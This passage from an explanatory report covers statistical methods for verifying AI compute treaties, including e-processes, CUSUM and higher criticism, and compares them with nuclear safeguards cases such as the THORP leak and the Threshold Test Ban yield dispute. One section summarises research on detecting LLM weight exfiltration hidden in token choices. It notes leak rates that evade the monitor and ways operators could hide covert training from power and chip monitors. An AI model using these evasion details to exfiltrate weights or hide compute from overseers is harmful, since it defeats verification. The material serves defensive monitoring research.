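Small groups of chips can be informative. A rack of 72 chips would average about one flag every two weeks by chance. Five flags in the same rack on the same day would happen by chance somewhere in the fleet about once in 40 years, although a failed cooling fan could also cause them.

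An operator who knows about the scan can spread hidden work thinly across the site, so that the verifier has only the fleet-wide count to detect it with. But chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, so spreading them out tends to slow the run. The scan should include groups of chips that share fast network connections, because an operator would most like to use those together.

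### When the best cut-off is unknown

So far, each chip has been flagged or not at a single cut-off of 0.1%. That cut-off may be poorly suited both to violations on a few chips with strong signals and to violations on many chips with faint signals. The table below compares a violation on 100 chips, whose scores average three standard deviations above those of permitted work, with one on 3,000 chips, whose scores average one standard deviation above.

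| Cut-off for a flag, in standard deviations | False flags expected | Excess from 100 chips, in standard deviations of the count | Excess from 3,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20,000 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 3.1 (the 0.1% rate) | 300 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 4.0 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 1.3 |

With the usual cut-off, a five-deviation rule would miss both violations. A looser cut-off catches the larger group and a stricter one catches the smaller, but the verifier doesn't know which kind of violation to expect.

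Higher criticism, which the statisticians David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed in 2004 from an idea of John Tukey's, tries all the cut-offs. For each false-positive rate *p*, the verifier counts the chips N(*p*) whose *p*-values are no larger than *p*, and measures how far that count is above expectation. The test statistic is the largest result over a range of cut-offs:

HC = max over *p* of [N(*p*) − *mp*] / √(*mp*(1 − *p*)),

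where *m* is the number of chips. Donoho and Jin studied signals that are both rare and faint. They proved that, as the number of independent tests grows, higher criticism detects every such combination of rarity and faintness that the best possible test could detect, without being told either quantity.

Some of these violations can be detected only as a group. The verifier can be confident that the fleet has too many high scores without being able to identify any one chip that was probably used to cheat. Such an alarm can justify re-computing a larger sample of the operator's work, but it doesn't identify which rack inspectors should open.

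At the strictest cut-offs, where the verifier expects only 0.04 false flags, a single flag is already almost five standard deviations above the expected number. The verifier can exclude such cut-offs from the search and, as with a scan, set the alarm level by simulating compliant fleets. Looser cut-offs flag thousands of compliant chips, so even a slight error in the *p*-values creates a large excess of flags.

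### Betting against compliance

A CUSUM test will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. An average of ten years between false alarms means about a 10% chance of one in any given year. The parties might prefer to limit the chance of any false alarm during the life of the treaty, which an e-process can do.

An e-process works like a gambler's capital. The verifier starts with 1 and repeatedly bets that suspicious events will be more common than permitted work allows. If the operator complies, the odds are fair or slightly unfavourable, so the capital does not tend to grow. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that under these conditions the chance of the capital ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the betting continues. The verifier can therefore check the capital after every reading and raise an alarm as soon as it reaches 200.

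*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested such a monitor on a related problem. An intruder who controls an inference server could steal a model's weights (its internal numbers) by encoding them in the word choices of ordinary-looking answers. To check for this, a trusted server repeats the request with the same random seed, the number that determines which token the model picks when several are plausible, and compares the results.

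Honest servers don't match perfectly, because rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. For the four models in the experiment, between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatch. Ortega-Fernandez and her co-authors therefore also measured the gap between the two leading tokens. Rounding easily explains a mismatch at a near-tie, but a mismatch at a wide gap is more suspicious. For each response, the monitor records whether any mismatch reached each of seven gap sizes.

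It keeps separate capital for each gap size and multiplies it after response *j* by

E<sub>j</sub> = 1 + λ<sub>j</sub> (A<sub>j</sub> − *q*).

Here A<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, *q* is an upper bound on how often honest responses contain one, and λ<sub>j</sub> is the size of the bet. The monitor must choose λ<sub>j</sub> before it sees the response. It bets nothing unless the mismatch rate in past responses exceeds *q*, and it never bets more than 0.5/*q*, so one response can reduce the capital by at most half. The final score is the average of the seven capitals.

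Suppose *q* is 10% and the monitor makes the largest bet, λ = 5. A suspicious response multiplies the capital by 5.5, and any other response multiplies it by 0.5. If suspicious responses occur 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. If they occur 30% of the time, the capital grows fastest with a smaller bet, λ ≈ 2.2, and typically reaches 200 after about 35 responses.

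For each model, the team used 125 honest responses to choose the gap sizes and another 125 to set the bounds. It set the bounds high enough that the chance of any of the seven being too low was at most 0.5%. Adding the 0.5% chance that the capital reaches 200 by luck gives an overall false-alarm limit of 1%.

The team then assembled 1,000 streams of 250 responses for each setting. It tested an intruder who doesn't know the seed and an informed one who does and leaks data only at near-ties. The informed intruder's leak rates ranged from about 0.01 to 0.05 bits per token.

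| Model | Uninformed intruder: median responses before alarm | Informed intruder, lowest rate: streams caught | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The e-process caught the uninformed intruder in every stream and raised no alarm on any honest stream. The team compared it with a rule from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which classifies a token as dangerous if it is both unlikely under the seed and far down the model's own ranking. Raising an alarm at the first dangerous token flagged 98–100% of honest streams and never caught the uninformed intruder, who used only highly ranked tokens. The comparison is a little unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues let users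 decide how to combine tokens into an alarm. But a stream contains roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens, so a rule that acts on single tokens would need an extremely low error rate.

The missed attacks are serious. The informed intruder could leak about 0.03 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B without ever triggering the alarm. Stealing a whole model at that rate would be very slow, but 250 responses would leak about 2,100 bits, enough for several encryption keys. The two models on which the monitor did worst also had more honest mismatches at wide gaps than the others, which made the intruder harder to detect.

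The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would provide, because all the honest streams for a model combined the same 250 responses in different ways. The 1% limit rests instead on a proof, which assumes that the requests, model, hardware and software have not changed since calibration. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that changing any of these may require recalibration.

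The betting method would apply to a compute treaty with few changes. A_j could record whether the monitor flagged a chip that day, or whether a re-computed record failed to match, and *q* would come from supervised recordings of permitted work. But the measured detection rates would not apply, because hidden training leaves different traces than weight theft does.

The main weakness would carry over too. An operator can cheat indefinitely if its work triggers flags no more often than *q*. With 125 calibration responses, the bound for an event that never occurred in calibration is still 5.6%, so a cheat could cause that event in one response out of twenty without giving the monitor a reason to bet. Longer calibration lowers the bound, which reduces how often a cheat could cause the event without prompting a bet.

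This monitor also has difficulty detecting a violation that begins late, because it bases its bets on the average of all past responses. If the example fleet used the same approach with daily counts, 19 days with 20 extra flags a day after a clean year would raise the long-run average by only one flag a day. The verifier could restart the e-process regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. The CUSUM test is in effect an e-process that restarts whenever its capital falls below 1, which is why it detects late violations but can't guarantee avoiding false alarms forever.

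### A day of power readings

Kimpson and colleagues use an e-process to combine the five-minute windows from their simulated site-wide power meter. The once-a-second rhythm that reveals training drifts during a real run, so their program divides each window into 16-second pieces and finds the strongest rhythm that changes only gradually from piece to piece. When the operator doesn't try to hide the training, the program detects at least 96% of windows containing it, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

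A day has 288 such windows, so acting on every flag would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. The team instead takes each window's *p*-value, from the ranking against 5,000 simulated windows, and converts it into a multiplier:

e = 1 / (2√*p*).

For permitted work the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. A *p*-value of 1% multiplies the capital by 5, and a *p*-value of 1 halves it. The alarm level is 1,000, which gives a false-alarm probability of 0.1% per run. The lowest possible *p*-value, 1 in 5,001, gives a multiplier of about 35, so two windows with that value are enough to raise an alarm after ten minutes.

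Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one hid it in most windows, by varying the amount of work between model updates so widely that the rhythm broke up. They then simulated 200 one-day runs for each of two versions of this method.

| Time watched | First version: runs detected | Second version: runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 3 hours | 95% | not stated |
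| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

In the first version, the operator escaped detection in 55% of individual windows, but every run was caught within six hours. In the second, it escaped in up to 73% of windows, and 13% of runs were still undetected at the end of the day. In 25 of those undetected runs, the capital did not grow on average, so watching for longer would not have helped.

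Both disguises slowed learning in a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter language model. To reach the same result, the first required 267% more training data and the second 93% more, or 81% more when the settings were adjusted to suit it. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the e-process raised three false alarms, or 0.15%, which is consistent with the 0.1% target. A simpler rule, which compares the number of flagged windows with the number expected by chance, raised two false alarms in 2,000 days but detected fewer of the hidden runs. It also required the verifier to decide in advance when to stop and count.

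At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, a verifier who restarted the test every morning at each of the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks could expect a false alarm about every 12 days. The real rate might be higher, because the guarantee holds only if windows of permitted work are independent. At a working site, one odd job might continue for weeks and affect thousands of windows. The program also detects any regular cycle, whether or not it comes from training. Kimpson and colleagues mention a graphics card whose power controller produced its own rhythm, and say that large batches of inference might also produce one. As the verifier pooled more hours of data, such a false signal would look more convincing.

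More data also can't resolve uncertainty about something the instrument doesn't measure. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden computing an operator could fit within a site's electricity use. Random meter noise averages out over a long recording, but the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator could run the declared work more efficiently than the verifier assumes and use the saved energy for undeclared work.

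They calculated from measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips that, in the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format.) They also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. With the strongest extra checks they considered, the limit fell to 5.9%. In the example fleet, that would still be enough for about 45 training runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP every month, and an extra year of readings would not lower the limit.

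### Near-real-time accounting

Nuclear inspectors were working on the same problem long before anyone proposed monitoring AI chips. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, traditionally stops once a year to measure everything it holds. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites Marvin Miller's estimate for the Japanese plant at Rokkasho. With a 1% measurement error and annual stocktaking, a loss would have to exceed 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities, before inspectors could be 95% confident of detecting it.

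Near-real-time accounting replaces the annual balance with frequent ones. Less material passes through the plant in a week than in a year, so the measurement error is smaller. Miller calculated that weekly balances could reveal the sudden loss of a single significant quantity. But a full stocktaking takes about a week, so for a weekly balance the plant has to estimate what is in its pipes and tanks while it keeps running.

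Frequent balances produce a series of small differences, which accountants can test for a persistent loss. *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA* (Beedgen, 1988) lists several sequential tests, including a CUSUM test with Page's thresholds. Annibal (1990) also studied Page's test as a way to monitor nuclear accounts. These tests work best when measurement errors are random. A scale that always reads slightly low adds the same error every week, so the running total grows as it would during a slow theft.

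THORP, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, was meant to be a model of near-real-time accounting. Its operator, BNFL, adopted the method because the plant held so much plutonium in process, according to Foulkes in *Production and Verification of Materials Measurement Data for Near Real Time Accountancy*. In 2001 BNFL and the European inspectorate, Euratom, described the system as fully operational.

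### The THORP leak

A pipe at THORP began to leak in or before August 2004. It fed a tank where staff weighed dissolved fuel for the nuclear material accounts. By the time anyone found the leak, on 20 April 2005, about 83,000 litres had collected on the floor of a sealed cell. Estimates of the plutonium in the liquid range from 160 to 190 kg, or at least 20 significant quantities. The liquid stayed inside the cell and nobody was hurt, but the leak went unnoticed for eight months at a plant under international safeguards.

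The signs accumulated on several instruments. Nuclear Engineering International gives the sequence from the operator's own inquiry:

| Date | Sign |
|---|---|
| August 2004 | The accounts for one batch of fuel are off by 0.59%, against a normal margin of 0.45% |
| 28 August 2004 | A sample from the cell's drainage pit contains 50 grams of uranium per litre |
| November 2004 | A sample from a second pit contains 9 grams per litre |
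| 15 January 2005 | The liquid level in the cell jumps by 8 cm and the temperature rises by 3°C |
| February 2005 | The second pit's sample contains 61 grams per litre |
| 17 March 2005 | The accounts for the next batch are off by 3% |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Two further results are off by 3.9% and 9% |

The first accounting difference was a weak signal, and it was reasonable to set it aside by itself. The uranium samples were strong evidence of a leak, since the pits should have been clean and the inquiry concluded that only a significant leak could explain them. But a computer link was down when the August result came through, so the laboratory faxed it to be typed in by hand, and nobody entered it until the leak was found. There is no evidence that anyone acted on the later samples either.

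Staff had stopped paying attention to the level gauge, which should have caught the leak directly. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) counts more than 100 spurious alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, and operators investigated only two of them. Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, add that the gauge had signalled a low level for 85% of its operating time since 2000. New alarms pushed older ones down the control-room screen. When inspectors looked into the cell, the gauge was stuck and showed a normal level.

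Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006), in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*, describe a plant design under which any change in a pit's level reading was cause for investigation. In practice, the operating instructions left staff to decide which changes were unexpected, and staff treated the gauge's alarms as flags they could ignore.

Better statistics would not have stopped staff from misinterpreting the March result. The 3% difference was already almost seven times the normal margin, and an independent check confirmed it. But staff believed that a leak of that size was impossible in such a modern plant, so they assumed there was a mistake in the complicated calculation, and work continued for another month. In terms of Bayes' rule, they had set the base rate so close to zero that hardly any evidence could overcome it.

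The accounts were also much slower than "near real time" implies. Livens and Bodel write that the figures could take more than a month to produce after a batch was finished, and that their purpose was to satisfy non-proliferation rules, not to monitor the plant. BNFL likewise said in its review after the leak that the system was not designed to track material in close to real time. Lyman concludes that the 2001 claim was a bluff. He also found no sign that Euratom, which had its own access to the plant's data, noticed the loss any sooner.

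A chip verifier could repeat these mistakes even with a flawless CUSUM test. If its engineers saw only the running total and its inspectors saw only the failed re-computations, each group could explain away its own part. The alarm rule therefore has to cover the instruments together and specify who must act when the total reaches the agreed level, and within how many days. At THORP, managers did not learn of the accountants' concern until the third bad result. Operations managers then put off the camera inspection because they did not know the reason for it and thought it unreasonable to give the shift team all the work.

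## Telling a shared fault from a coordinated violation

All these ways of pooling flags assume that permitted work produces false flags independently on different chips. A hidden training run uses many chips at once, so its flags are correlated, and the verifier relies on that correlation to detect it. However, a bad software update also produces correlated flags. Correlation between chips is therefore the best sign of a deliberate violation, but it is probably also the most common cause of false pooled alarms.

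### What a small correlation does to the count

Suppose each of N chips has a false-positive rate *q*, and the correlation between any two chips' flags is *r*. The variance of the daily number of false flags is then

N × *q* × (1 − *q*) × (1 + (N − 1) × *r*).

With *r* at zero, the last factor is 1 and the example fleet's standard deviation is 17 flags. But that factor multiplies *r* by almost 300,000, so even a tiny correlation can account for most of the standard deviation. When *r* is 0.0001, a chip's chance of a false flag on a given day rises only from 0.1% to 0.11% if another particular chip has one, a change nobody would notice. Yet the fleet's standard deviation rises to about 96, and an alarm set at 387 flags goes off on nearly one compliant day in five.

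| Correlation between chips | Standard deviation of the daily count | Time between false alarms at 387 flags | Alarm level at five standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 3,000 years | 387 |
| 0.000003 | 24 | about a decade | 419 |
| 0.00001 | 35 | 5 months | 473 |
| 0.0001 | 96 | 5 days | 782 |

Raising the alarm level to 782 would stop most of the false alarms, but the 1,000 disguised chips that add 100 flags a day would then almost never trigger an alarm. Monitoring more chips doesn't help either. If errors were independent, the count would vary less relative to its average as the fleet grew. With *r* at 0.0001, the standard deviation stays at about 32% of the average however many chips the verifier adds.

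The table assumes that the fleet's overall false-positive rate varies slightly from day to day, in the last row by about 0.03 percentage points either side of 0.1%. The same correlation could instead come from one bad day in a hundred, with about 950 extra flags. False alarms would then occur once in a hundred days instead of once in five. A verifier could measure daily variation within a few weeks from the scatter of the totals, but if the correlation came from rare bad days, the verifier would have a 74% chance of seeing none in the first month.

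### Faults that chips share

Nobody has run a treaty monitor on a large fleet, so there is no record of one failing on thousands of chips at once. Most of the likely causes of such a failure have precedents in other systems, though some of those precedents are only loosely comparable.

- **A firmware or driver update, or a change of settings.** In a study of AI servers, *Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that badly configured network cards could stall the GPUs. A stall changes a chip's power draw.
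- **A bad batch of components.** The newly introduced chips in the *SIGMA* cluster had several times as many disruptions per chip as more mature fleets.
- **Heat.** Midday temperatures slowed Meta's Llama 3 training run by 1–2%.
- **A power disturbance.** In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously.
- **An expired certificate.** Attestation relies on digital certificates, which have end dates. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's equipment cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain.
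- **A new kind of permitted work.** Kimpson's monitor was in alarm almost constantly on idle chips when its reference left them out. A popular new type of AI model could have the same effect at every site that adopted it.
- **An error in the verifier's own software.** In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security monitoring software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 1979 and 1980 faults inside the American missile-warning system produced false warnings.

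The Virginia case is a warning against assuming that separate buildings, or even separate companies, have separate faults.

### Finding the cause

Suppose the example fleet produces 600 flags one day instead of 300, just after the operator has installed a new driver on a third of the chips. If the driver caused the increase, the updated chips should produce about 400 flags instead of 100, and the others should produce their usual 200. If the extra flags are all in one network cluster, on old and new drivers alike, the update is a poor explanation. The verifier can make the same comparison by component batch, by building and by the hour the flags began, if it already has a register with these details for every chip.

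The verifier can use chips that the suspected fault did not touch as a control group, even when the flag rate drifts across the whole fleet. If the rest of the fleet has a third more flags than usual, the verifier should expect about 13 flags from a cluster of 10,000 chips instead of 10. A cluster with 110 flags still stands out, even on a day when the fleet-wide total is useless. Chen and colleagues make a similar comparison with software that reports imbalances between servers. The method does not work for a violation spread evenly over the fleet, which leaves no unaffected chips to compare with.

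Staggered updates guarantee a control group. If the operator first updates 1% of the chips, those chips should normally produce about three false flags a day. An update that raises the false-positive rate tenfold would increase that to 30, so the verifier would discover the problem before it affected the other 297,000 chips. But an update that raises the rate by only 10% would take about 300 days to show up clearly in so small a group. Across the whole fleet, it would add 30 flags a day, enough to set off the CUSUM test in less than a week.

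An operator could disguise a hidden run as a fault by starting it on the night of a driver update, on the chips that had just received the update. Choosing those chips at random makes this harder, but the operator still learns which they are when installing the update. The verifier should therefore also try to reproduce the fault by running known work with the new driver on a few chips under supervision.

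Suppose the test indicates 300 extra flags a day, but the fleet's total is 700 instead of the predicted 600. If the verifier knows the driver's effect exactly, the remaining 100 flags are four standard deviations above expectation. If it knows the effect only to within about 20%, they are unremarkable. A fault can hide a violation, so finding a fault does not rule one out.

A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons. A driver update might corrupt on-chip telemetry without affecting a current probe on the supply cable, although it could also change the chip's actual power draw. A voltage dip could disturb both but would leave a recording of network traffic intact. An operator trying to pass off a violation as a fault would need a fault that affected every sensor able to detect the run.

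Agreement among ten counters in the same server is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent measurements. Chen and colleagues recorded about 150 types of measurement on each machine and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.998 between processor stalls and related counters, such as cache misses. If the errors of ten counters had a correlation of 0.9, averaging them would reduce noise only as much as averaging 1.1 independent counters. The published correlations are between readings rather than errors, but a single disturbance would probably affect many of the counters at once.

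The verifier can also check whether the flagged chips could have worked together on a training run. Flags look more like a fault than a training run if they are scattered across chips with no fast connection between them, or if they rise and fall with the afternoon temperature. An operator might leave a fault unrepaired to hide a training run, which would take 3,000 chips four days to finish, so there is reason to agree on a repair deadline in advance.

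When a fault makes the readings impossible to judge, the verifier should treat the affected chip-hours as unmonitored and ask for other evidence, such as re-computation of the declared work. Even a short gap matters, because the whole fleet could finish a forbidden run in under an hour.

All these comparisons require some readings without the fault. A verifier that calibrates its monitor on one kind of hardware and uses it on another may have no such readings, because the same error affects every one. American analysts had this problem with Soviet nuclear tests for more than a decade.

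### The dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. As van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification*, the limit had little to do with what anyone could measure. Nixon went to Moscow with a proposal of 100 kilotons, and Henry Kissinger raised it to 150 after learning overnight that the defence secretary would accept no less. Both countries began observing the limit in 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990.

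With no access to the Soviet test sites, the United States had to infer the size of each explosion, its yield, from seismic waves. Analysts measured the magnitude of the P wave, the first to arrive, at many stations and averaged the results. They then converted magnitude to yield with a formula based on explosions of known size. In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) give one for large explosions at the Nevada test site:

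log<sub>10</sub>(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95.

The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly, so a Soviet explosion looked much larger than an American one of the same yield. Seismologists call this difference the bias and correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the Soviet magnitudes. After 1976, the largest Soviet tests reached a magnitude of about 6.2. Whether they broke the treaty, and by how much, depended heavily on the correction.

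| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Yield of a magnitude 6.2 test by the Nevada formula |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 (US government, from 1977) | 350 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh, for Semipalatinsk) | 170 kilotons |

An American test had already shown that the Nevada formula could overestimate yields. In 1965 the United States exploded LONGSHOT, an 80-kiloton device, in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well. The formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. In 1977 the scientific panel of the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests agreed that a correction was necessary. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The smaller correction reduced the chance of missing a violation but raised the chance of a false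 accusation.

Others thought even this correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued in 1984 that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow. The suspicion was understandable, since a government that wants to avoid a quarrel has a motive to find a correction that eliminates the apparent violation, but LONGSHOT had shown the problem nine years before anyone signed the treaty.

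In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the limit (Reagan Library, 1984). His officials repeated the charge for years. Van der Vink and Paine attribute these findings to the low correction.

### Why more tests did not settle it

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, examined the accusation. Its analysis depends on distinguishing random error from systematic error, which pushes every estimate the same way.

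Officials usually described the uncertainty as "a factor of two", meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Defense Department told senators that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore actually have been 300, which made cheating sound easy. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and that the chance of two such explosions both measuring that low was about 1 in 1,600. The error was just as likely to make a test look too large, so a cheat could not rely on it to hide a violation.

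Random error also makes compliant tests look like violations. About half of all tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit should measure above it. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 measured above the limit, depending on the method, as did roughly as many American tests when analysts treated them the same way. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance. It compared the limit to a speed limit, which police enforce with some allowance for error, and suggested that an estimate would have to reach 180 or 190 kilotons to indicate a likely violation.

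Because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either could ask for consultations about them.

This allowance for random error does not correct a bias. If the right correction is 0.4 and analysts use 0.2, the Nevada formula makes every yield estimate 1.8 times the true value, so a series of 150-kiloton tests will appear to average about 270. Suppose each estimate also has a random error of a factor of two. After 25 tests, the analysts would be 95% confident that the typical yield was between 230 and 310 kilotons. After 200 tests, the range would narrow to between 250 and 280, making them more confident of a violation that had not happened.

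Evernden and Marsh ran into a mild version of this problem. Even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest Soviet tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons, with a standard error of only 5 to 10. That would be strong evidence of a breach if the conversion formula were exactly right, as the standard error assumes. But they warned that a slight mistake in the formula, or in the assumed properties of the rock, could account for the excess.

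Combining different kinds of measurement reduces random error, just as adding tests does. If Z methods have independent errors and each is accurate to within a factor of K, the combined factor is K<sup>1/√Z</sup>, so three methods accurate to within a factor of two give a combined factor of 1.5. The greater benefit is that methods with different biases may disagree. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh found that, without a correction, P waves made Soviet tests look three to four times larger than Rayleigh waves did, a gap too consistent to be explained by random scatter.

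An explosion can distort Rayleigh waves by releasing stress already present in the rock. Evernden and Marsh therefore also used P-wave travel times, which depend on the same rock properties as the absorption. That method gave a correction of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk, close to the Rayleigh-wave result.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The most direct way to remove a bias is to measure something whose size is already known. The treaty's original protocol required each country to supply data on two calibration explosions from each geologically distinct part of its test sites, but only after ratification. The Senate held up ratification partly because it doubted the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately, which delayed the data that might have resolved that doubt.

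President Reagan wanted to measure the yield of nuclear tests with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the expanding shock wave crushes the cable at a speed that indicates the yield. In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try this method and seismic measurements on one explosion at each country's test site. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the project, in which weapons scientists from the two countries worked together for the first time.

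The governments kept the official results secret, but newspapers reported some. According to van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for the Nevada test on 17 August, over the treaty limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported a seismic estimate of 140. The State Department declared the test compliant. CORRTEX was supposedly the more direct method, but it had its own systematic errors, since a one-metre error in the distance to the cable could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

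The Soviet explosion followed on 14 September. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) reports two estimates from on-site measurements, 115 kilotons by the Americans and 122 by the Soviets. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) calculated 113 kilotons for the same test, using seismic formulas they had derived beforehand. This was good evidence that seismology could measure Soviet tests accurately with a suitable correction.

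In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling the violations "likely" and wrote only that past evidence had suggested them. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with making ratification possible in December, under a protocol that included seismic and on-site measurements.

Calibration did not settle the political argument behind the technical one. Van der Vink and Paine contend that the administration exaggerated the uncertainty because it wanted to keep testing, and that it liked CORRTEX partly because the method could not help verify a complete test ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured tighter limits, but he and Van der Vink also cite a former Defense Department official who described the same motive. Panda and McKeon likewise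 consider politics the main obstacle to nuclear verification throughout its history. A government that wanted a compute treaty to fail could exaggerate a monitor's uncertainty in the same way.

Agreeing to calibration can also be evidence of compliance. The Office of Technology Assessment noted the argument that the Soviet Union would hardly have let Americans calibrate its test site if it had been cheating, because better formulas would also improve the estimates of past tests. An operator that lets inspectors run known workloads on its chips takes a similar risk if the verifier has kept its old readings.

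One calibration may not cover even a single site. Sykes found that the bias changed from south-west to north-east across the Soviet testing area, and he had to divide the area into three parts to get estimates better than a factor of 1.4. With these improvements, he still estimated five tests under the treaty at 157 to 170 kilotons, above the limit of 150. He judged all of them consistent with compliance, but could not rule out a breach of 10% or less. By contrast, he estimated a test in July 1973, before the limit existed, at 193 kilotons, which was clearly above 150. Similarly, a monitor calibrated in one hall of a data centre might need a new calibration in the next, where the chips were the same model but the power supplies and cooling were different.

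## How the nuclear test ban system screens out ordinary earthquakes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, so analysts have to decide whether a tremor was an explosion at all. In the earlier dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, everyone knew that the Soviet Union was setting off nuclear explosions and argued only about their size. Most tremors are not explosions, since a typical day brings more than 100 detectable earthquakes. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has sorted these events for 25 years and counted how many remain after each stage of screening. Few other monitors have such a long record of dealing with constant false alarms and almost no violations.

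### From a tremor to a bulletin

The CTBTO's instruments record shaking in the ground and sound in the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactivity. CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified facilities of 337 planned. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes what happens to the seismic and sound recordings.

At each station, a computer compares the average amplitude of the last few seconds of signal with that of a longer stretch, and registers a detection when the ratio passes a threshold. The threshold can be low because a detection at one station has no consequences unless detections at other stations match it. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, used the same principle with a more sensitive detector that compares incoming signals with recordings of past events. He allowed each station about one detection a minute, or 4,320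 over three days. Once he required detections at different stations to fit the same place and time, only 30 events remained in a region of western China about 750 km across.

In the routine system, software matches detections from different stations and issues three successive lists of events, within one, four and six hours, all before anyone looks at the data. The later lists include data from auxiliary stations and from sound waves, which travel slowly through the air.

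Analysts then review every event on the third list. They delete events that aren't real, separate those that the software has merged, and search the recordings for any it missed. This roughly halves the number of events. According to Kitov, only about 60% of the events in the final Reviewed Event Bulletin began on the automatic list. On those figures, for every 100 events in the bulletin, the software lists about 200, of which analysts keep 60. Analysts find the bulletin's other 40 events themselves.

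*Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, counts 34,849 reviewed events in 2024, or 95 a day. The yearly total has mostly stayed between 34,000 and 39,000 since 2009. The exception was 2011, when the Tōhoku earthquake in Japan and its aftershocks helped push the total to nearly 45,000.

A final program screens the reviewed events automatically and puts each one into one of four categories.

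| Result of screening, 2024 | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below magnitude 3.5, so not considered | 13,100 | 37.7% |
| Screened out | 10,400 | 29.9% |
| Insufficient data for any test | 6,300 | 18.0% |
| Tested but not screened out | 5,000 | 14.4% |

The program removes only the 10,400 events in the second row. The other 24,400, or 67 a day, go into the Standard Screened Event Bulletin. The program removes about half of the events large enough to test, ranging from 45% of the smallest to 95% of the largest. Screening therefore works worst on small events, which a cheat would be most likely to produce.

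### The screening tests

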